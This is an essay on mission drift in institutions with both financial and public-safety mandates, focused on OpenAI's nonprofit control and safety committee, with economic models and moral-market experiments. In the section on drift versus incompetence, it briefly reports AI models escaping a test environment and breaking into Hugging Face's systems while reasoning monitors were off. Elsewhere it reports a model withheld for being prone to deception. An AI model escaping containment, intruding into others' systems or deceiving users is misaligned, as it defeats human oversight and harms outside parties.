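# Mission drift in institutions with both financial and public-safety mandates

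## What a dual mandate is and how drift can be recognised

A *dual mandate* is a legal or constitutional duty to pursue two goals at once. The best-known example is the US Federal Reserve, which must aim for both stable prices and high employment. Development banks, some pension and wealth funds, and companies controlled by a nonprofit or a trust must earn a financial return and also serve a goal that earns no money, such as public safety. Most of the time they can pursue both goals without choosing between them. They have to choose when, for example, a safety committee asks to delay a product that the company's revenue depends on.

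OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has such a committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Its members include some directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the SSC can halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, published the testimony. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion that same month. There is no public information on which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost.

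### The terms

*Mission drift* is a lasting shift in an institution's decisions away from its non-financial goal, without an open decision to abandon that goal. A single bad decision or a careless speech by the chief executive is not drift. The term has been used in microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people, where the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus accused several lenders of drifting toward profit. In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) argue that social enterprises are hard to govern because they must account for two kinds of performance and because they must do so to several groups with different interests. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the narrower term *amoral drift* for market pressure that leads a company to shed social commitments its shareholders may favour.

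A *costly choice* is a decision in which keeping to the non-financial goal lowers returns. Such choices are the main test of drift, because when the same action serves both safety and profit, observers cannot tell from it which goal the institution puts first.

A *fiduciary duty* is the legal duty of directors or trustees to act with care and loyalty for a stated person or purpose. Pension trustees owe this duty to the fund's members. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe the duty to the charity's purpose, and usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce it, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

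The *public benefit corporation* (PBC) lies between the nonprofit and the ordinary company. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, introduced the form in 2013. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider the interests of workers or neighbours only insofar as this benefits stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. The Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance three things: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

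The PBC form gives directors a great deal of freedom and outsiders almost no rights. Under the same statute, standing to gain from the public benefit does not give a person a claim on the directors. Stockholders can sue, but courts apply the business judgment rule, which means they defer to decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest. A board is therefore well protected whether it gives up revenue for safety or safety for revenue. There is little case law, and *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first Delaware ruling on the duties of PBC directors came only on 29 July 2026. The court held that PBCs are not bound by the Revlon duties, which oblige an ordinary board to seek the best price when it sells control of the company.

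Leaving PBC status is also fairly easy. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to enter or leave it without a supermajority vote of its stockholders.

### Three groups for comparison

A *development finance institution* (DFI) is a publicly backed lender or investor meant to further development while covering its costs or earning a return. One large DFI is the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for financing private companies. Governments provide a DFI's starting capital and appoint its board. The DFI borrows much of the rest of its money cheaply on bond markets because lenders trust the governments behind it. Bondholders and rating agencies watch its loan losses closely. People harmed by a project have less influence over it. The IFC has environmental and social standards and an ombudsman's office that hears complaints, but that office can only investigate,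 mediate and publish its findings, not cancel a loan.

Public pension funds get their money from worker and employer contributions, and sovereign wealth funds get theirs from state income such as oil revenue. Some have an *ESG mandate*, a rule that the fund weigh environmental, social and governance matters or exclude certain companies. Trustees or a finance ministry set the policy, and professional managers carry it out. In a few countries, including Norway, a separate ethics council recommends exclusions. The managers report their return against a benchmark, often to a hundredth of a percentage point. On ethics, the public typically gets a list of excluded companies and a voting record, but it is hard to tell from these whether any company behaved better as a result.

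A *foundation-owned company* is a business controlled by a nonprofit foundation that owns it, such as the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk or the Danish brewer Carlsberg. Its money comes from sales and often also from outside investors, who accept that the foundation will outvote them. The foundation's board chooses the company's directors, and it is bound by the foundation's statutes and overseen by whatever state authority supervises charities. Such companies have been rare in the United States since the 1970s, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls them "hugely understudied" there. A foundation can act as a *mission guardian*, meaning a person or body, not chosen by investors, with the power to put a company's mission above profit. A trust can also be a mission guardian, even if it owns very little.

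### Who holds AI assets under such mandates

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest holder of this kind. It appoints all the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it also held 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed in October 2025. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion. At that valuation, a delay that took 1 percent off the company's value would cost the Foundation about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it said in March it would spend over the following year. The body that guards the mission therefore loses money it could otherwise give away when its caution lowers the company's value.

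Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, separates voting power from financial interest. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects some of the company's directors, but the trust's shares carry only a very small financial claim, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped design the trust.

Pension and wealth funds are in the reverse position, with a lot of money and very few votes. A fund that invests across the stock market holds shares in Microsoft, which held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI Group at the October 2025 closing. It also holds shares in Alphabet and Amazon, both large investors in Anthropic. The fund can vote at Microsoft's annual meeting but has no direct say in whether OpenAI releases a model.

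### What resembles drift

An open change of policy can look like drift from a distance. When a parliament debates a fund's exclusion rule and votes to drop it, the fund's mandate has changed, and the public can see who is responsible. The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to classify. It registered as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024. The public learned of this only later, when CNBC reported on the state's records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. This was a formal decision but hardly an open one, since anyone could have read the filing but nobody announced it.

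Incompetence can also look like drift. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain point out that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company's monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on those tests. These facts fit a company that had come to prefer speed to safety, but also one whose engineers misread some strange logs. One way to distinguish drift from incompetence is to see which way the errors tend over time. An incompetent institution should sometimes waste money on needless caution, whereas a drifting one will mostly err on the profitable side.

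An institution may also change its goal because it has learned that the old one was mistaken. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". It later kept its strongest models closed, arguing in part that publishing them would help people misuse them. That may well be a real lesson, but a closed model is also much easier to charge for, so this change alone cannot show whether OpenAI learned or drifted. An institution that is really learning should sometimes revise its goal in ways that cost it money. If every revision happens to save money, learning starts to look like the less likely explanation.

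### Three signs and their false alarms

Changed wording is the easiest sign of drift to find, but also the weakest, because lawyers rewrite documents for many reasons. OpenAI has reworded its mission statement over the years, and critics have put much weight on the changes. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with a California AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls this a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework, since it lacks, among other things, the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. But OpenAI faces legal penalties if it breaks the newer framework, and any cautious lawyer promises less in a document that carries penalties. The older framework also stayed in force. Unchanged wording can mislead too, because an institution can keep its mission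 statement while changing what it does.

Budgets and staffing are better evidence of drift than a reworded slogan, because people and money spent on one goal are not available for the other. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone dedicated to helping the SSC, whose members are part-time, although the Foundation had hired people to run its grantmaking. This is a reason for worry, but it could be a false alarm. The memorandum with California obliges the company to lend the nonprofit staff and resources free of charge, so company employees may be helping the committee. Headcounts can mislead at other institutions too. A safety team can shrink because its members moved into product groups and continued their safety work there, or grow while its share of a fast-growing company falls.

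Choices that cost an institution money are the strongest evidence of whether its mission has drifted. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had planned to release the model in October, and it had proved more prone to deception than its predecessors, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. On its face, OpenAI put safety ahead of revenue.

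Even so, a purely commercial company might also have held the model back, because a model that deceives its users is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. The delay may also have earned some goodwill, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while their companies were under pressure over misuse. Beaumont does not estimate the lost revenue or mention any role for the SSC, so it is unclear whether the guardian mattered at all. Conversely, a release that goes ahead over internal objections can look like drift when the objectors were wrong about the risk. The decision-makers' beliefs at the time matter more than the outcome, and a series of decisions is much better evidence than one.

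### Four questions for every case

A dam loan, a tobacco exclusion and a chatbot release have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable:

- What was the goal, in the terms that bound the institution at the time?
- What did keeping it cost?
- Who had the power to decide?
- What did they do?

The question about power should be answered both for legal authority and for power in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. He returned within days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

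Kolter testified that the SSC asked for two delays, which it had the power to require. The goal was OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and on safety matters the memorandum bars the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests. The cost of the delays is not known. If each one held up a minor model for a week, they are poor evidence of whether the committee could delay a launch worth billions.

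### Two limits of the evidence

Case histories are a biased sample, because journalists, courts and inquiries study institutions where something went wrong. Suppose that 10 of 100 institutions drift and all 10 become famous, while only 1 in 30 of the others is the subject of a book or an inquiry. A reader then finds ten failures and three successes, and concludes that about three-quarters of such institutions drift, when only a tenth do. An opposite bias also exists, since institutions advertise their own sacrifices and drift that causes no visible harm may never be discovered. Nobody knows how far the two biases offset each other. Case histories can show how drift happens and which powers failed to stop it, but not how often it happens. Research on social enterprises does not fill the gap either. Wolf and Mair (2019) concluded that little was known about which governance mechanisms keep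 such organisations to their mission.

The comparison is also limited because most of the institutions pursued development or ethics, and few had the job of preventing rare disasters. A development bank can count the loans that reach poor regions each year, and anyone can check whether a fund still owns a company it promised to sell. Efforts to prevent rare disasters produce no such yearly signal. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless company runs a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a careful one runs 0.5 percent. The careless company still has about an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, against 95 percent for the careful company, so a decade without a catastrophe barely helps to tell them apart. Boards that guard against rare disasters therefore get much less warning of their own drift than development banks do. If development banks drift even with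 yearly figures, that is a bad sign for AI companies, but if they hold firm, that should reassure AI companies less than drift should worry them.

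## Theory: why a body with two goals favours the one it can measure

Safety is hard to reward because nobody can measure a disaster that did not happen. Economists have studied the same problem in more ordinary jobs, such as teaching. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will probably work harder at what the tests cover, but they may stop encouraging curiosity or teaching good writing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled jobs like this, in which one worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them.

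### How a reward for revenue reduces safety work

In the model, an employer wants several things done and a worker decides how much effort to put into each. The employer cannot see that effort but can tie pay to noisy measures of the results. Earlier models had a single task, so a bigger bonus led to more effort, and the main drawback was that the worker bore more risk. With two tasks, a bonus for one also draws effort away from the other.

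A small example with invented numbers shows how strong this can be. Let e1 be effort on revenue and e2 effort on safety, and let b1 and b2 be what the worker gains from a unit of each. The gain from safety need not be money, as it can include conscience, professional pride or fear of blame. The effort costs the worker

½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2

The squared terms mean that each kind of work gets more tiring the more of it one does. The number k measures how far the two tasks compete for the same hours and attention. The worker keeps adding effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns, so that b1 = e1 + k·e2 and b2 = e2 + k·e1. Solving these together gives

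e1 = (b1 − k·b2)/(1 − k²)

e2 = (b2 − k·b1)/(1 − k²)

When k is positive, the reward for revenue lowers safety effort. With k = 0.5 and the reward for safety fixed at 0.6, the efforts are:

| Reward for revenue (b1) | Revenue effort (e1) | Safety effort (e2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

Raising the reward for revenue from 1.0 to 1.2 cuts safety effort from 0.13 to zero, even though the reward for safety stays the same and nobody has decided to care less about it. For a worker who already puts 1.2 units of effort into revenue, even the first bit of safety work costs 0.6 per unit (k times 1.2), which is all it earns. An outsider comparing the company's safety policy and safety bonuses before and after would find no difference.

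The employer can raise the reward for safety by 0.1, which brings safety effort back to 0.13, or it can cut the reward for revenue. If it cannot measure safety work at all, it can only cut the reward for revenue. If the worker's 0.6 comes purely from conscience, and a unit of revenue effort is worth 1.2 to the employer and a unit of safety effort 1.0, then Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, ignoring measurement noise, gives a best reward for revenue of 1.2 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.7. This is well below the 1.2 that a unit of revenue effort is worth.

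Their most extreme result concerns tasks that draw on exactly the same attention. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and cares about both punctuality, which is easy to measure, and careful work, which is not. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, shifts all the contractor's attention to speed, so the best contract is a fixed fee. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks, as long as neither task pays extra. Defenders of nonprofit companies rely on much the same assumption.

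There is some evidence that employers behave as the model suggests, though it hardly proves the model. At the time, fast-food franchisees in the United States kept at least 90 percent of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by arguing that a franchisee will look after the restaurant's long-term value anyway, because the franchisee owns it, whereas a manager on commission might run it down.

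The result also depends on k being positive. If safety work makes revenue work easier, k is negative and a higher reward for revenue raises safety effort too. With k = −0.5, raising b1 from 1.0 to 1.2 increases safety effort from 1.47 to 1.60. Some of an AI company's safety work is probably like this, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Delaying a finished product for safety reasons is different, because the company loses sales every week. The theory therefore predicts drift only where the goals compete, which is also where choosing safety means giving up revenue.

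### Why rare disasters make this worse

In the example, the reward for safety was half the highest reward for revenue. When disasters are rare, it is hard to make the safety reward even close to that large.

Suppose a company runs a 1 percent risk of a disaster each year, and a precaution would halve that risk. Over a chief executive's five-year term, the precaution lowers the chance of a disaster from about 4.9 percent to about 2.5 percent. It therefore prevents a disaster in only about 2.4 terms out of 100, and those terms look the same as the roughly 95 in which no disaster would have happened anyway.

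If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the precaution saves an average of $500 million a year, so it is well worth buying at $200 million a year. But the accounts show $1 billion spent over the five-year term and no benefit.

A bonus for a term without a disaster would be an expensive fix for the board, because a careless executive would collect it 95 percent of the time and a careful one 97.5 percent of the time. The safety bonus would have to be about $41 million to make up for $1 million of revenue bonus that an executive gave up by being careful, and most of the money would go to people who had just been lucky.

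Boards can instead reward something they can count, such as completed tests or a low number of near misses, but employees can game such measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. A bonus for few near misses similarly gives employees a reason not to report them.

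Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this theory to US federal agencies. Biber expects them to do worst on goals that conflict with what they see as their main job and that outsiders cannot easily monitor. The main case is the Forest Service, which critics have accused of putting timber ahead of wildlife and water. Biber stresses that an agency can neglect a goal even if no industry has captured it and its staff are not lazy. Appointing a more principled head might therefore not change much.

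### Separating the two goals

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting anything important, while the second should have weak ones. For example, a company could put its sales staff on commission and its safety staff on a flat salary. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, contrasts this with Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's argument against combining conflicting tasks in one job. An analyst who has to make the case both for and against a product launch has little reason to work hard at either, because good findings on one side cancel out good findings on the other.

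Government officials rarely earn bonuses, but they care about their reputations and their next job. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, modelled how these career concerns work in an agency with several missions. Future employers judge an official's talent by results. Good results are a fairly clear sign of talent when the agency has one mission, so effort improves the official's reputation. With several missions, luck in each makes talent harder to judge, and extra effort improves the official's reputation less.

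The problem is worse when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is really pursuing. Dewatripont and colleagues call such missions "fuzzy". If people in finance expect the head of a development bank to pursue profit, they will treat profit as the sign of talent, and an ambitious head will pursue it. Tirole (1994), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, had already observed that rational officials might follow any of several missions. They may not choose the one the legislature cared about most.

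Dewatripont and colleagues conclude that officials who specialise have stronger incentives, and that agencies with several missions have less autonomy. They also find that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission. This suggests that hiring people whose standing depends on their profession is one way to protect a goal that is hard to measure. An engineer who wants the respect of other safety engineers risks losing it by signing off a bad design, whatever the employer pays for.

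But separation has limits, because someone still has to decide whether to release a product, and that one decision produces both the revenue and the risk. Biber thinks that splitting an agency is often not feasible, and considers giving a second agency a say instead. The second agency might only comment, like a lobbyist inside government, or it might be able to block decisions, like a regulator. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is closer to a regulator because it can halt a release. Blocking powers protect the neglected goal better, but they cause more delay and litigation. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, also about government agencies, warns that separating conflicting missions or ranking them can lead to neglected goals or coordination failures.

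### Where the pressure for profit comes from

The multitask model predicts drift only if something raises the reward for revenue over time or weakens the people who keep it low. Otherwise, an employer who valued safety and understood the model would set a low reward for revenue and leave it there.

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales trace the pressure to the market for shares. Their 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, introduced the idea of amoral drift, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out its steps. A shareholder might own 100 shares in a clean company, worth $100 each. A bidder offers $110 a share and plans to raise profits by polluting. If the choice were hers alone, she would refuse, because she would give up $2,000 to prevent the pollution and selling earns her only $1,000. But she is one of many thousands of shareholders. If her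 shares have a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, the harm counts for only about $2 in her decision. She therefore sells, and so do others who share her preferences.

The board can foresee this. To keep its job, it adopts the polluting strategy itself, so that no bidder can profit by offering to do so. Drift can also happen without a bidder, because boards tend to believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

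A vote on the pollution itself should go differently. The sale pays the shareholder $1,000 whether or not her shares were decisive, but her vote matters only when it is decisive, and then it determines both the money and the pollution. She would weigh the pollution, at $2,000, against the $1,000 payment and vote against it, however many other people were voting. The argument therefore rests on the assumption that people care much less about a harm when they do not feel decisive, which experimenters have since tested.

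Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder could resist drift with charter provisions, shares with unequal votes or a board like that of a charitable foundation, all of which take power away from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic have limited shareholders' power in similar ways, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whom the company cannot do without.

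Employees paid only a salary tend to prefer stability because a failed gamble may cost them their jobs, while employees with shares also gain if the gamble succeeds. In the year to February 2024, the valuation at which OpenAI's staff could sell shares rose from $29 billion to $80 billion. Something like b1 therefore nearly tripled without any change in their contracts, and in the example above a rise of one fifth was enough to end safety work. The comparison is loose, since one engineer's effort barely moves the share price. Shares probably affect people's daily work less than they affect which side people take in big company decisions.

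Suppliers can have even more leverage than ordinary investors, who can only sell their shares or complain. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Still, the evidence for the superstakeholder theory is thin. It rests largely on Altman's return in November 2023, and the chapter presents its reading of that episode as speculation.

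One option in the chapter is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on safety results. This raises b2 in the multitask model, but safety is still hard to measure. Such awards typically run for three years, while some risks from AI may take much longer to appear. Whoever measures safety would also control everyone's pay, so the chapter favours an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Another option is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting the owners who pushed them to do so. A company can issue such debt only if enough investors will accept a low return for the sake of the mission, and a startup cannot easily reach the small investors who might.

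In *A Model of Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, the pressure comes directly from funders. At first, donors who want to reduce poverty supply all the money, and lenders serve the poorest. Then a funder who wants profit offers money on competitive terms. To earn the necessary return, the most effective lenders move part of their lending from the poorest borrowers to less poor people who take larger loans.

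Each dollar now reduces poverty by less, but the lender has enough extra dollars to reduce it by more in total. Suppose a lender with $10 million of donations achieves one unit of poverty reduction per dollar, or 10 million units. With $30 million of mixed money, it achieves only 0.6 units per dollar, but 18 million units in total. A purist would call this drift, but the lender could reasonably answer that it is doing more good.

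AI companies can make a similar case for raising capital, but the argument is weaker for them. A bigger lender that is less focused on poor people may still lend them more in total. An AI company that triples its budget and spends a smaller share of it on safety can also do more safety work in total, but it may build more dangerous systems too. Whether the public is safer then depends on whether the safety work grows faster than the danger.

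### The case that nonprofit control can hold

The opposing theory also starts from what buyers cannot measure. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofits exist because of "contract failure". A frail nursing-home resident, for example, cannot judge the care well or easily move elsewhere. A nonprofit cannot distribute its profits to the people who control it, so the resident's family has some assurance that they will not cut corners to enrich themselves.

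Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer formalized a version of this idea in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). Suppose a nursing home can save $100 by skimping in ways that no family will notice, but the person in charge would feel guilty enough about it to pay $60 to avoid the guilt. The owner of a for-profit home can keep the $100, so he skimps. The head of a nonprofit can only spend the money on perks, perhaps a nicer office that is worth $40 to him, so he doesn't skimp. Families who understand this will pay more for the nonprofit home. A selfish founder may therefore choose the nonprofit form, because the higher price can be worth more to him than the right to take out cash.

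This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep incentives weak when quality is hard to measure. It also explains why the incentives might stay weak, since the law forbids the organization's leaders to strengthen them later. But the argument depends on customers who will pay for quality that is hard to measure. A nursing-home resident's family will, because the resident is at risk. Most people an AI disaster would harm are not the company's customers, and they pay nothing extra for caution. Nonprofit control might still restrain the company's leaders, but it would not bring in the money to pay for that restraint.

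The ban on distributing profits binds the OpenAI Foundation but not the shareholders of the company it controls. Under OpenAI's earlier structure, investors agreed to cap their profits at up to one hundred times their investment. Such a cap does not weaken the incentive for investors who are still below it, because they gain from each extra dollar of profit just as they would without a cap.

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak emphasise who chooses to work for an institution. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), workers who share an employer's mission put in effort without large bonuses, and a labour market that matches them with like-minded employers makes both more productive. If such a worker in the earlier example gains 0.9 instead of 0.6 from a unit of safety effort, then with the reward for revenue at 1.2, safety effort is 0.40 instead of zero. It falls to zero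 only when that reward rises to 1.8.

Committed staff can therefore withstand a good deal of commercial pressure, but not an unlimited amount. A fast-growing company may struggle to keep hiring them. When it pays in shares that may make people rich, it attracts many who would have come without the mission, and it cannot easily tell them from committed applicants.

Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, make the broadest case for the nonprofit form. They point out that contract failure cannot explain why nonprofit foundations control companies that make beer, chocolate and furniture, since buyers can judge the quality of these products themselves. Standard theory also predicts that such companies will be badly run, because no outside shareholder can discipline the managers. Hwang and Lund argue that a believable purpose can replace much of the monitoring that shareholders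 would otherwise do.

Hwang and Lund argue that a purpose helps managers choose when goals conflict. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia, whose stated purpose is to save the planet, expanded its repair and second-hand business knowing that this would cut into sales of new clothes. They add that a purpose also motivates staff, that performance pay can crowd out this motivation, and that employees who believe in the purpose may enforce it against their managers. They contrast this with Amazon, where more than 450 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police, and the company refused.

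Hwang and Lund cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, in which firms whose purpose was clear to their staff had better financial results. This suggests that purpose need not ruin a business, but it doesn't show whether the firms kept to their purpose when doing so cost money. Hwang and Lund also cite closure rates for hospitals, which are about 0.9 percent a year for for-profit hospitals and roughly 0.2 percent for nonprofit ones. These rates don't show whether the hospitals that stayed open kept to their missions.

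Hwang and Lund also acknowledge that nonprofits generally face a higher cost of capital. Many of their successful examples are low-margin businesses, such as schools and makers of generic drugs, where it helps not to owe shareholders a return. The leading AI companies need enormous amounts of outside capital, so the theory may fit them less well.

### Predictions that separate the two theories

Both sides agree that strong rewards for revenue damage any safety work that competes with it, but they dispute whether legal form and committed staff can protect that work once an institution needs a lot of money from investors.

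If the drift theories are right, costly safety choices should become rarer after profit-seeking investors put money in or the staff's shares rise sharply in value, even when the charter and the mission guardian stay the same. If the commitment view is right, little should change as long as the people in control cannot take the profits for themselves. Researchers would have to follow the same institutions before and after the money arrives, because institutions that seek such money may have been more commercial from the start.

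The two sides also disagree about goals that are hard to observe. The multitask model implies that institutions neglect these first. A development bank might meet its yearly quota of loans to poor countries while neglecting villagers displaced by a dam. Hansmann's theory and the Glaeser and Shleifer model imply that nonprofit control helps most when quality is hard to observe. Comparing nonprofit and for-profit providers on outcomes that customers cannot see would test this, although a good result in nursing homes would be weaker evidence about harm to people who are not customers.

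The theories also predict different behaviour from staff. If the superstakeholder theory is right, employees with large shareholdings should side with growth when it conflicts with safety, whereas Besley and Ghatak's motivated workers would resist or leave. The crisis of November 2023 does not show which is right, because saving the company fits both accounts. Hwang and Lund interpret it as employees protecting the mission from a misguided board, while *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes them as protecting their shares. A better test would be a safety delay shortly before a planned sale of employee shares, when caution would clearly cost the staff money.

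Hart and Zingales's argument supports the case for mission guardians on one point. If shareholders give up their principles because they do not feel decisive, a foundation or trust that controls the board should be less likely to do so, because it knows its decision settles the matter. A pension fund that owns a fraction of a percent of a company has much more reason to think its shares make no difference.

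## Experiments on giving up money for a principle

In their account of amoral drift, Hart and Zingales assume that when people's own choice seems to make no difference, they will accept a harm they would otherwise refuse. Economists have tested this by offering people real money to do something most of them consider wrong.

### Markets or repetition

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants first watched a video of gas killing mice. The mice on offer were left over from animal research and laboratories would normally have killed them, so the experiment saved some, but participants learned this only afterwards.

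In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46 percent of the participants who decided alone took money in exchange for letting a mouse be killed. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, knowing that a mouse would be killed if they made a deal, and 72 percent of the sellers accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 76 percent, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Falk and Szech concluded that trading weakens people's concern for third parties.

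Luetge and Rusch (2013), in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, objected that the experiment could not show which alternative to markets would do less damage. Falk and Szech replied that trading might weaken morals because traders see others trading, a buyer and a seller can share the guilt, and each can think someone else would have made the deal anyway.

There was a more basic problem with the comparison. People who decided alone did so once, while the pairs bargained for ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Their 604 students in Zurich could gain up to 20 Swiss francs, but taking the money cancelled a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. These are the shares willing to cancel the surgery for 10 francs or less:

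| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The number of rounds made a significant difference, but the market did not. The ten-round figures count anyone who accepted 10 francs or less in at least one round. The share doing so in any given round stayed roughly level, so people did not become steadily more willing to accept, but many wavered. Among those who decided without bargaining, about 60 percent changed their minimum price at least once. Some 90 percent of these waverers would take 10 francs or less in the round when their minimum was lowest, but only 42 percent would when it was highest. Judged by each person's median price, the share is about 57 percent with or without a market, still well above the one-round result.

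A lapse by an institution matters more when it cannot be undone. A pension fund that buys tobacco shares one year can sell them the next, so its usual behaviour matters most. An AI company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them, so one lapse in ten decisions may be enough to do the harm.

The experiment also found that more people give in when the price is higher. Among people who decided once and without bargaining, 41 percent would cancel the surgery for 10 francs or less, and 62 percent for 20 francs or less. They probably knew that others would disapprove, since 61 of 62 other students surveyed by Bartling and colleagues said most people would find taking the 20 francs unacceptable. These sums are tiny compared with an executive's stock. If the proportion willing to give in keeps rising with the price, the experiment understates the temptation, although a real decision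 may also do far more harm than cancelling one operation.

### When nobody feels decisive

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested whether people are more willing to cause harm for money when someone else may cause it anyway. They put 128 people into groups of eight and let each person take or refuse €10. If even one person took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. At least one person in every group took it, so all the groups' mice died. Overall, 58.6 percent of people in these groups took the money, compared with 46.0 percent of people who decided alone about one mouse.

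Suppose a participant would rather lose €70 than have eight mice die. Deciding alone, she would readily refuse €10 to let them die. In the group, her refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. If she puts the chance of that at 10 percent, refusing is worth only €7 to her and costs €10, so she takes the money. Falk and colleagues estimate that participants on average put the harm of eight deaths at about €71. Most groups therefore produced a result that their members would have paid to avoid.

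Participants who thought they were more likely to be decisive were also less likely to take the money. They might have invented those beliefs to excuse themselves, so the researchers asked 87 outsiders, who had no reason to make excuses, to estimate the chance of being decisive in a charity version of the experiment. The outsiders' estimates were very similar to the participants'.

The charity version also matters because it used new participants. The mouse experiment probably shares its comparison group with Falk and Szech's paper, since both groups have 124 people and the same result, so the two mouse results are probably not independent. In the charity version, participants could keep €10 or give €15 to children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money. In groups of eight, where one person keeping the money canceled the whole group's donation, 58.3 percent kept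 it, and every group lost its donation.

When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, people deciding alone behaved almost exactly as before, but selfish choices rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups, which had just learned that someone had destroyed their donation. Most group members had greatly overestimated their chance of being decisive, so some of their restraint in the first round was due to that mistake. Employees who have watched a company ignore several objections may likewise decide that their own is unlikely to change the outcome, and stop objecting.

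In another version, the eight people chose one after another. Once someone had taken the money, about 95 percent of those who followed took it too. Still, some people refuse whatever the others do. In the mouse experiment, about 18 percent of the people who were certain that refusing would not matter refused anyway, whereas Hart and Zingales's shareholder would have sold in the same position.

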